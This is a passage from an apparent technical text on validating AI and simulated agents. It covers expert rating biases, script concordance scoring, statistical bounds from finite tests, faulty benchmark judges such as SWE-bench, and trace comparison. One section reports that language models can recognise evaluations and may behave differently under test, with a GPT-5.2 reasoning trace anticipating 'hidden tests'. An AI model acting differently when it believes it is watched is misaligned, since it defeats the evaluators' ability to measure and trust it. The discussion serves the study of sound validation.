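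In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (2004), Goerger, Darken and McGinnis tested how well such experts judge. They recruited 182 lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare from a course at Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia. The officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defence in a computer model of the base's training village. They then answered 159 questions on worksheets adapted from those the Army uses to evaluate real platoons and squads. The researchers told some officers that they were seeing a live exercise and others that it was a simulation. Different groups used a pass-or-fail, five-point or seven-point scale.

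All the officers in a session saw the same behaviour on the same screen, but their ratings were inconsistent with each other on 50 of the 159 questions. The researchers also checked each officer's answers for four biases.

| Bias | How the researchers identified it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The officer gave no definite answer to 20% or more of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | The officer kept to his first impression in more than 90% of later answers, despite contrary evidence | 30 (16%) |
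| Confirmation | The officer's overall verdict did not fit his ratings of the parts | 55 (30%) |
| Contrast | The officer became much harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

97 officers (53%) showed at least one bias. One officer with contrast bias was harsher than the researchers' answer key on 20% of the first 45 questions. After watching the soldiers perform a task badly, the officer was harsher than the key on 57% of the remaining questions.

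Some of these labels seem unfair. One officer answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he thought the simulation did not show him enough to judge, which may have been a sensible response to a two-dimensional map. An officer whose overall verdict was harsher than his ratings of the parts may have seen one mistake that would have got the squad killed.

The result depended on which officers' ratings were included. Behaviour counted as valid if its average rating was at least 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all officers included, the simulated soldiers narrowly passed on individual skills (0.675) and the squad leaders' performance (0.694), but failed on two further questions about the quality or realism of their behaviour (0.636 and 0.654). When the researchers removed the officers who showed a bias, all four averages rose to between 0.76 and 0.81. Anyone who removes experts from a panel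 should therefore set the rule for doing so before seeing the ratings, because otherwise they could remove experts to get the result they want.

Officers' beliefs about the source of the behaviour had little effect on how many showed a bias, so Goerger and colleagues conclude that the Army's checklists work as well for simulated soldiers as for real ones. The rating scale had more effect. Pass-or-fail ratings were more consistent and closer to the key for whole tasks and scenarios, while the seven-point scale did better for the small steps within a task. "Consistent" means that an officer's rating of a task fitted his ratings of its parts. The study did not ask officers to judge the same behaviour again on another day.

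Goerger and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Train the experts beforehand with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, and remove those who will not follow the procedure.
- Describe in words what the points on the scale mean, either just the two ends or every value for every question.
- Let experts give more weight to the steps that they think matter most.
- Use a computer program to warn an expert when his overall rating does not fit his other ratings.

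The effect of removing biased officers was tested, but the other remedies are recommendations. The weights need care because an expert who chooses them after reaching a verdict can make almost any verdict fit the parts without having judged any better.

### Giving credit for a minority answer

Goerger and colleagues mostly wanted to reduce disagreement. Medical educators who use the script concordance test accept that good doctors disagree and allow for it in the marking. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, give an example about a 58-year-old woman who has had attacks of vertigo for two weeks. The question has three parts:

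1. You are thinking of a particular diagnosis, benign positional vertigo.
2. You then find out that the attacks last 30 minutes.
3. Does this make the diagnosis more or less likely, on a scale from −2 to +2?

A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions independently. The most common answer earns a full mark. Any other answer earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common one. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, by Wan, Tor and Hudson, also gives this formula. Suppose six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +2 then earns 3/6 = 0.5, an answer of 0 earns 1/6, or about 0.17, and a negative answer earns nothing.

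Experts do not score 100% on such a test. A doctor whose answers followed the same pattern as this panel's would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77 on this question. An examinee's score therefore needs to be compared with experts' scores and cannot be read as the percentage of correct answers.

Liam McCoy and colleagues used the test on language models. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten medical datasets, with results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The final version, published in 2025, covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. Models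 matched or outperformed students on several of the examinations, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the scores do not show how well current systems perform.

McCoy and colleagues found that models tuned for reasoning gave extreme answers too often and tended to change their answers when new information should have made no difference. The researchers interpret this as overconfidence, which may well be right, but the scoring also penalises extreme answers for a reason largely unrelated to medicine.

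In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) found that answers at the ends of the scale earn less on average than answers near the middle, because of how test writers select questions and a statistical quirk of the format. When they reanalysed an earlier test, they found that somebody who answered 0, the midpoint, to every question would have outscored most of the actual test takers. They also object that studies of the test's reliability generally ignored differences between panels, between panellists, and between one sitting and the next. They conclude that test makers should not use this scoring method.

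They also argue that partial credit makes the marking illogical, because an answer further from the most common one can earn more than a closer one. For example, if five panellists choose +1, four choose −1 and one chooses 0, a student who answers −1 (the finding makes the diagnosis less likely) earns 0.8, and one who answers 0 (it makes no difference) earns 0.2.

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, keep the style of question but change the scoring. Physicians wrote questions about 194 real emergency cases, in which the evidence arrives in stages. Two other emergency physicians answered independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues compare each model with the settled answers using weighted kappa:

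κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / 4

Here O is how often the physicians chose i while the model chose j, E is how often this would happen by chance, and w is the penalty. When the physicians chose +2, the penalty is 0.25 for answering +1 and 1 for answering −2. A model that always answered 0 would get a kappa of 0, so the trick that Lineberry and colleagues found no longer works.

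In a 2026 update of the study, seven of the eight models had weighted kappas between 0.65 and 0.69. These scores can't be compared directly with the physicians' 52.6%, which is a plain percentage. The final rankings of possible diagnoses allow a fairer comparison. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the best model, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.63 with the settled ranking. The true gap is probably wider, because each physician helped set that ranking and would presumably agree with it more than with the other physician.

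The models did much better when they could read the physicians' reasons. GPT-5.2 Thinking put the right diagnosis first in 70% of cases without the reasons and in 88% with all of them. Mehandru and colleagues caution that the reasons may have helped partly by showing which diagnosis deserved attention.

### Making one standard out of several experts

Developers have to combine the experts' verdicts to decide whether an agent passes or fails. Suppose five pilots review the TacAir-Soar wingman that kept its course until its leader authenticated himself. Four say it should have turned at once. The fifth, who knows the local procedures, correctly says it was right to wait.

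Taking a majority vote among experts takes little effort and usually improves accuracy, but it discards the minority answer, which is sometimes correct. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which three senior physicians judged each case and the researchers took the majority verdict, or the median when the answer was a number. If each expert is right 89% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 96% of the time. Such experts would split two to one on 30% of cases, and the outvoted expert would be right in about one in nine of those splits. Developers who record the splits can review them later.

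Discussion gives the fifth pilot a chance to mention the procedure, and he may convince the other four. It is probably the best method when one expert knows a relevant fact that the others don't. But he may give in because he is the most junior person in the room or bad at arguing. Agreement after discussion is therefore a poor measure of how far the experts agreed on their own, so they should write down their verdicts before they start talking.

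Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a statistical method in 1979 that gives more weight to reliable experts, even when nobody knows the right answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at the right answer in each case.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each expert makes each kind of mistake, such as accepting a bad action.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, now giving more weight to the experts who seem more reliable.
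4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Weighting experts by their accuracy can favour the minority's judgement over the majority's. Suppose two experts who are each right 70% of the time accept an action, and one who is right 95% of the time rejects it. If good and bad actions are equally common, the odds that the action is good are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.29 to 1, so the probability that it is bad is about 78%.

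The method estimates each expert's reliability from agreement with the other experts. If the fifth pilot is the only one who knows the procedures, the others will outvote him whenever the procedures matter, and the method may rate him as unreliable. The basic version also assumes that experts make mistakes independently, so it counts four pilots who learned the same wrong habit as four separate pieces of evidence.

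Developers can instead keep the whole spread of answers, as in script concordance testing. The wingman would then earn 1/4 for waiting, and the results would show that one pilot disagreed. But this method also gives credit to wrong answers chosen by a minority of experts, and developers would still have to decide whether the agent should pass. It also needs a larger panel, because three experts can't show much of a spread. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes an attempt to use six language models as the panel. That is much cheaper, but differences among six models may be a poor guide to where doctors disagree.

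Developers cannot show from the votes alone that the fifth pilot was right, however they combine them. They need other evidence, which for the wingman could be the procedures. A hospital can often check a disputed diagnosis against later test results. A drug company that ranks trial sites can wait to see how many patients each chosen site enrols, but it will never find out how many the other sites would have enrolled.

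## Theory: what a finite set of test cases can show

Even if experts agreed on every verdict, developers would still have to infer from the tested cases how the agent would behave in untested ones. Suppose an agent that flies aircraft passes 300 test cases. Logically, this shows only that it behaved correctly in those 300. A programmer could get the same perfect score with an agent that looks up the right response to each of the 300 cases in a table and flies into the ground in every other situation.

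A bad agent can get the same results as a good one on 300 test cases, though nobody would build such an agent on purpose. Any conclusion about the 301st case therefore needs a further assumption, either about the agent or about how developers chose the cases.

### Proving correctness from tests

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that no such assumption would turn testing into proof. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that developers can try them all, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, but few programs are that small. Dijkstra gave the example of a computer with 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At about 16,000 per second, the computer would take more than 30,000 years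 to do each of them once.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, were more optimistic. They looked for conditions under which passing a test would prove a program correct, and studied rules for choosing test cases, such as "run every line of the program at least once". Their proof needs a rule with two properties:

- The rule is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same result, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
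- The rule is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the rule exposes it.

Suppose a rule has both properties and the program passes one test set that satisfies the rule. If the program contained an error, another test set that satisfies the rule would expose it. The two test sets would then give different results, which cannot happen if the rule is reliable, so the program is correct.

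The proof is correct, but it helps only developers who can show that their rule has both properties. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that there is no general method for doing this. He called a test set reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program contains one. Every program has such a set, because one failing case is enough for a faulty program and any set will do for a correct one. However, no mechanical procedure can find a reliable set for every program.

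Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand raised an objection to these two properties in 1980, which Zhu, Hall and May report in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. For any given program, every rule is reliable, valid or both. If no test set that satisfies the rule exposes an error, the program passes them all and the rule is reliable. If at least one of them exposes an error, the rule is valid. Whether a rule is reliable or valid therefore depends on the errors in the program, which the developers are still trying to find. A rule that can catch only one of a program's two bugs stops being valid once somebody fixes that bug.

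### Grouping similar situations

Wallace worried that developers testing one situation from each group of equivalent ones would run out of time before they finished. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe a problem that more time would not solve. One case can stand for its whole group only if the program succeeds on every case in the group or fails on all of them. To draw the groups that way, developers would already have to know where the program fails.

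Suppose a developer groups together all situations in which a single enemy aircraft approaches from ahead. He tests one, and the agent handles it well. But the agent may still fail in another where fuel is low, because the rule for turning home contains a mistake. Once someone has discovered this, it is obvious that low fuel needed its own group. Hamlet and Taylor illustrate this problem with a joke from the cartoonist Walt Kelly about an archer who shoots first and then paints the target where the arrow lands.

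They also work out what perfect groups would involve, using a program that labels triangles from the lengths of their sides. Each group contains all the inputs that have the same correct label and get the same label from the program. Equilateral triangles that the program labels "equilateral" form one group, and isosceles triangles that it wrongly labels "equilateral" form another. If the program passes a test from every group that has any members, it is correct. But a tester who tries only equilateral triangles will never find out whether the group of mislabelled isosceles triangles is empty. Someone has to prove that it is, which amounts to proving the program correct without testing it.

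Test cases can show more if developers know more about how the program is built. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* covers only programs whose control structure has a limited number of states. A radio procedure might have three: waiting for an order, checking who sent it, and carrying it out. If the developers know that there are no hidden states, they can test every transition. Assuming there are none is reasonable for a radio procedure, but hardly for a whole pilot or a large language model.

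An assumption is easier to challenge if someone has written it down. Bernot's *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (1992) treats the adequacy of a test set as dependent on explicit hypotheses about the software. Developers who test an agent against experts could state their hypotheses in ordinary language, for example "we assume that altitude makes no difference to which aircraft the agent attacks". A sceptical pilot could then suggest cases in which altitude might matter.

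### The 3/n bound

Dijkstra noted that his computer would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime. He still wanted every possible multiplication to be correct, but many users would settle for knowing how often an agent will fail in the situations it actually encounters. Developers can estimate that rate by sampling those situations.

Let p be the agent's failure rate, meaning the probability that it fails on a random case from its conditions of use. If the cases are independent, the probability that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen n passes and no failures can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%, the largest failure rate left is given by

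(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. With 300 passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/300 = 1% at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Similar reasoning can bound the number of expert traces needed for behaviour bounding.

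"95% confidence" describes how the method performs over many uses. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will pass 300 cases in a row only about 5% of the time, so developers who require 300 straight passes will seldom accept such an agent. The probability that a particular agent is good, given that it passed, may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

An agent can pass every test case and still fail often enough to matter. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of passing all 300. At a failure rate of 1%, an agent flying the 200 or so sorties of RoadRunner '98 would fail on about two of them. If the agent fails one of the 300 test cases, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

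### Three billion hours

The best-known reliability requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The official figure excludes software faults, but engineers have often asked whether software could meet it. For continuous operation, n in the 3/n bound is the number of hours instead of the number of cases. To show that software meets the requirement, developers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy of the system some 340,000 years.

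Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even this strict requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for a single system, and an airliner has many that could cause a crash.

Testing several copies at once saves time, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates the expected wait for a system that is ten times more reliable, with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single copy would take 1.1 million years to fail on average, and the first failure among 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

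They allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and developers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could observe enough inputs, about 14 million, in 16 days. Somebody also has to decide whether each response was right, which would take an expert more than 500 years of full-time work at five minutes per response.

Littlewood and Strigini take a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate (the prior) and updates them after the test. They describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

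R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, a is 1, b is 0, and the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours and a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Developers would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion.

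This observer would also be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the two approaches agree. A more optimistic prior reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in that figure before testing starts.

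### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound is valid only under four conditions:

1. The test cases are a random sample from the conditions of use.
2. The cases are independent of each other.
3. Nobody changes the agent after the tests.
4. The judge notices every error and reports none that are not there.

Real tests often fail to meet the first condition because developers don't know how the agent will be used. Suppose the wingman loses sight of its leader in 5% of real missions, the agent mishandles half of those missions, and none of the 300 test cases includes this situation. The agent may pass every test and still fail on 2.5% of missions. The agent's use can also change over time. At RoadRunner '98, the trainees improved during the week, so the agents met different situations on Friday than on Monday. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more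 reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Test cases that repeat each other are not independent. If developers take 30 missions and produce ten versions of each by changing the weather, the agent may pass or fail all ten versions together. In the worst case, the 300 cases count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound is about 10% rather than 1%. Counting every decision in a flight as a separate case causes the same problem, since a pilot who has misunderstood his orders may get the next 50 decisions wrong as a result.

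Developers break the third condition whenever they fix a bug. A fix can introduce a new error, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time without failures. If a developer keeps fixing an agent until it passes the same 300 cases, he has fitted the agent to those cases, so the final score is very weak evidence of its failure rate, and he needs 300 new cases to test it. With agents built on language models, the supplier may also update the model after the tests, which changes the agent even if its developer has done nothing.

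Repeated fixing also brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini report that the estimated mean time to failure of a command and control system rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing. Frequent errors tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

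### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge misses 30% of the agent's errors. He reports only 0.7p of the cases as failures, so if he reports none in 300 cases, the bound applies to 0.7p:

0.7p < 1%, which gives p < 1.4%

Developers would need about 430 cases to get back to 1%. That is a modest increase, but the figure holds only if the judge misses errors at random. If he never notices late radio calls, the agent could be late in all 430 cases and he would miss every one.

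An error that is hard for one expert to see is probably hard for another too, which limits how much a second judge helps. Two judges who each miss 30% of errors would both miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but they would both miss more if they tended to miss the same errors. Programmers have the same problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

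A judge can also reject correct behaviour. This happened on a large scale with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used to compare their models. Each task comes from a real open-source project in which a programmer fixed a problem. The model gets a description of the problem and has to change the code. The judge is a program that runs hidden tests on the changed code, and those tests came with the programmer's fix, so the expert standard is one person's solution.

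For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
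- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. In one task, the original programmer had fixed three problems, but the description covered only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set of 500. If all of them were impossible and the others were sound, a model that made no mistakes would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress. Three experts had checked every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but let these faults through.

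OpenAI audited only tasks that its model had trouble with, so the audit was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions but likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones. A later audit looked for both problems in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found it in 4.1%.

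False alarms make the 3/n bound hard to use at all. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct behaviour, a perfect agent has only about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 cases in a row. The developers will have to look into every reported failure, and they may be tempted to explain away the real ones. They could instead correct the failure rate for the judge's mistakes. If the judge reports a share q of cases as failures, catches a share s of real errors and wrongly rejects a share f of correct behaviour, then

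q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge marks 3% of cases as failures and catches 70% of errors. The agent's true failure rate is about 1.5% if he wrongly rejects 2% of correct behaviour, but about 0.7% if he wrongly rejects 2.5%. Developers would need to know the judge's error rate very precisely to rely on the corrected failure rate.

### Agents that recognise a test

Sampling also relies on the agent behaving in a test as it would in the same situation in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the higher emissions on the road.

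Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from evaluations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The experiment shows that models could tell the difference when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Models have also improved a good deal since then.

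In OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, one task could be passed only by adding a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had this parameter and that "hidden tests" would check the new behaviour. One example can't show how common this is, but GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and every frontier model in the audit could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. The models' training data evidently included some of this material, so they could pass by reproducing what the original programmer had done.

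Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the 300 test cases as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 cases then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recordings of real work, but they can't easily check whether they have succeeded.

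### Getting more out of the cases

Developers can divide the conditions of use into groups and decide how many cases to take from each, instead of sampling at random. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose emergencies make up 1% of an agent's work. A random sample of 300 cases will contain about three of them, which is far too few to estimate how often the agent fails in emergencies. If developers take 150 emergencies and 150 ordinary cases and the agent passes them all, they can say that it fails in less than about 2% of emergencies. But the bound on its overall failure rate rises to about 2%, from the 1% they would get if it passed 300 random cases. This is often worth it when emergencies are where people get hurt.

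Unlike testing one case per group, stratified sampling doesn't require the cases in a group to be equivalent, as long as developers sample at random within each group and know how common the groups are. It may also be better at finding errors than its critics thought. Gutjahr (1999) shows that testing by groups compares more favourably with random testing when the analysis accounts for testers not knowing the failure rates beforehand.

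Developers can also search for failures by deliberately testing strange or difficult cases. This is usually the quickest way to find bugs, and Hamlet and Taylor consider deliberately chosen cases the only way to address rare catastrophic failures before release. But they warn that such cases are not representative of daily use, so a search that finds nothing does not give a failure rate. Finding a failure can establish a minimum rate. For example, if the agent always fails when its leader's radio breaks, and the radio breaks on 2% of missions, then the agent fails on at least 2% of missions.

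The Bayesian approach can use other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier agents, but it normally needs a complete prior, and people rarely have beliefs that detailed. Researchers at City University in London, including Littlewood and Strigini, helped develop a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Observers state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

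Suppose he can justify only a 50% probability that the agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to know how sure he can be that it is below 1%. In the worst case, the agent either fails exactly 0.1% of the time or just over 1% of the time. It would pass 300 cases with probability 0.74 in the first case and 0.049 in the second. After 300 passes, the probability that its failure rate is below 1% is therefore at least

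(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.049) ≈ 94%

If he had started with a probability of 10%, the result would be only 63%. With this method, he doesn't have to invent details, but he still has to defend his starting probability. A good track record supports only a moderate starting probability. If a company's ten previous agents all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about a 92% chance that the next one will too. Even this figure holds only if the new agent is like the old ones.

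### Proof in place of testing

Dijkstra's answer to the limits of testing was to prove a program correct by reasoning about its code. Such a proof can cover infinitely many situations without sampling them. But this method, called formal verification, needs the complete specification that experts can't supply. A proof that an agent follows a pilot's stated rules will not reveal any rules the pilot forgot to mention.

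Littlewood and Strigini raise two other problems. The proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expect better tools to reduce the number of mistakes in proofs but not to remove the mismatch. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that nobody keeps records of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

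Proof is more useful for the parts of the task that people can specify. The rule "Never descend below 500 feet except to land" is precise enough for developers to enforce with a small, separate program that blocks any command that would break it. They can then prove properties of that program without understanding the language model or thousands of rules behind the agent. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions separate and simple for much the same reason. An agent with such a guard may still fly very differently from an expert, so developers need test cases for the rest of its behaviour.

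### How much confidence developers can afford

In practice, the number of cases is usually limited by the experts' time. The figures below assume that the agent passes every case, that the cases meet the other conditions for the bound, and that an expert needs half an hour to judge each one.

| Cases passed | Failure rate below (perfect judge) | Failure rate below (judge misses 30% of errors) | Expert time |
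|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 14% | 15 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 1,500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.014% | 15,000 hours |

A small company can manage 300 cases, and a large one could manage 3,000 if the agent matters enough. The last row would take one expert seven or eight years. An automatic judge would be much cheaper, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that when simulated tests become cheap, doubts about the test equipment and the judge matter more than the number of tests. If the judge misses one kind of error, running it on 30,000 cases won't reveal those errors.

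They also deny having set a fixed limit on what developers can show. The strength of the claim developers can make depends on the system, the evidence and how sure they want to be. When the evidence can't support the failure rate that a job requires, it may be possible to change the job. Under British guidance for nuclear power stations in the early 1990s, for example, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, something other than the software had to provide the extra protection. A drug company could similarly have a person check an agent's ranking of trial sites before anyone acts on it. A failure rate of 1% might then be acceptable, if the person still notices a bad ranking after seeing 99 good ones.

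## Experiments with planted errors: comparing records of behaviour

Experts rarely have time to judge as many runs as the 3/n bound requires. A program can do part of the work by comparing behaviour traces, the records of situations, goals and actions described earlier. The expert performs the task several times, the agent performs it too, and the program lists the differences between their traces for a person to check.

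Such a program may miss errors or report harmless differences. Developers can't easily measure how often this happens with a real agent, because they don't know how many errors the agent contains. Researchers therefore plant errors in a working agent and count how many the program finds.

### Counting edits

The simplest comparison uses edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one sequence into another. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces one item. Suppose a pilot and an agent both meet two enemy aircraft while on patrol:

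| Step | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol | Patrol |
| 2 | Call command centre | Call own wingman |
| 3 | Attack first enemy | Attack first enemy |
| 4 | Attack second enemy | Fly to waypoint |
| 5 | Report result | Attack second enemy |
| 6 | Return to base | Return to base |

Three edits turn the agent's sequence into the expert's, and each corresponds to a type of error in Wallace's classification:

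- Replace "call own wingman" with "call command centre". The agent did the wrong thing in place of the right one, which is an error of *commission*.
- Delete "fly to waypoint". The agent did something extra, which is an *intrusion*.
- Insert "report result" before the return to base. The agent left something out, which is an *omission*.

The edit distance is therefore 3. But replacing the agent's actions at steps 2, 4 and 5 also takes three edits. On that reading, the agent flew to a waypoint when it should have attacked, and attacked when it should have reported. A pilot would probably find the first explanation more sensible, but both give the same edit distance.

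Ties like this are common. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (2026) classifies 47.5% of 1,586 pairs of agent runs as "alignment-unidentified", because equally short lists of edits left it unclear where the differences lay. In such cases, a developer can trust the distance but not necessarily the accompanying list of errors.

For longer sequences, a computer finds the distance by building up from shorter ones. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of the expert's sequence and the first j items of the agent's. It is the smallest of three totals:

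- D(i−1, j) + 1, which treats the expert's latest item as one that the agent left out
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which treats the agent's latest item as an extra
- D(i−1, j−1) + s, which pairs the two latest items with each other

Here s is the penalty for replacing one item with the other, and is 0 if they are the same. *AgentLTL* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that use software tools, sets s to 1 if the agent calls the wrong tool and 0.5 if it calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. Suppose the recorded correct run calls tool A and then tool B. If the agent calls A with a wrong argument, then an unnecessary tool C, then B correctly, the distance between its run and the recorded one is 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5. AgentLTL converts this into a training reward of e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. The agent gets the full reward of 1 only if it reproduces the recorded run exactly, even if other runs would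 have been just as good.

*ARCHER* (2026) divides the distance by the length of the longer sequence, so that long and short runs can be compared. The agent in the table would score 3/6 = 0.5. But an agent whose only error in a 200-step mission was attacking without clearance would score 0.005. Neither scoring method accounts for how much harm an error does.

The number of edits can also be a poor guide to the number of faults in the agent. If the agent attacks two aircraft in the wrong order, correcting this takes two edits. If it wrongly decides to go home early, nearly everything it does afterwards may count as an error. Wallace calls the first mistake in such a chain the primary error and the later ones secondary, since fixing the first would also fix the rest.

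### Too many correct sequences

An expert who can do a task in several ways must record several traces to show them. In Wallace's version of the method, a program first removes information that makes no difference to the expert's behaviour. It then compares each agent run with the expert run most like it, and reports the edits needed to make them match. This works well if the expert has demonstrated nearly every acceptable sequence.

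But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With s different goals and actions, there are sˡ sequences of length l. One of Wallace's test tasks has 32 goals and actions, and a run contains 20 to 30 of them. There are 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of length 20 alone. Nearly all of them are nonsense, such as opening a door before unlocking it, but this method has no way to encode the rule that doors must be unlocked first.

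Even the sensible sequences of actions soon become too numerous to record. If a task has two goals and the expert can achieve each in four ways, there are 16 combinations. With ten such goals, there are more than a million. An agent that uses a correct but unrecorded combination will appear to have made errors. The comparison becomes harder if the runs diverge early, because the agent and the expert then face different situations.

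### Writing the constraints by hand

Developers can write constraints that every correct run must satisfy instead of listing whole sequences. Murphy and Pazzani's *Revision of Production System Rule-Bases* (1994) takes this approach with CLIPS-R, which repairs programs written in CLIPS, NASA's tool for building expert systems. For example, the user can specify the order in which a program should display information, or the facts it should have stored at the end. CLIPS-R finds the cases a program handles wrongly, looks for changes to the program's rules that would fix them, and picks the change that most improves the program overall, according to a companion paper in the *Third Conference on CLIPS Proceedings* (1994).

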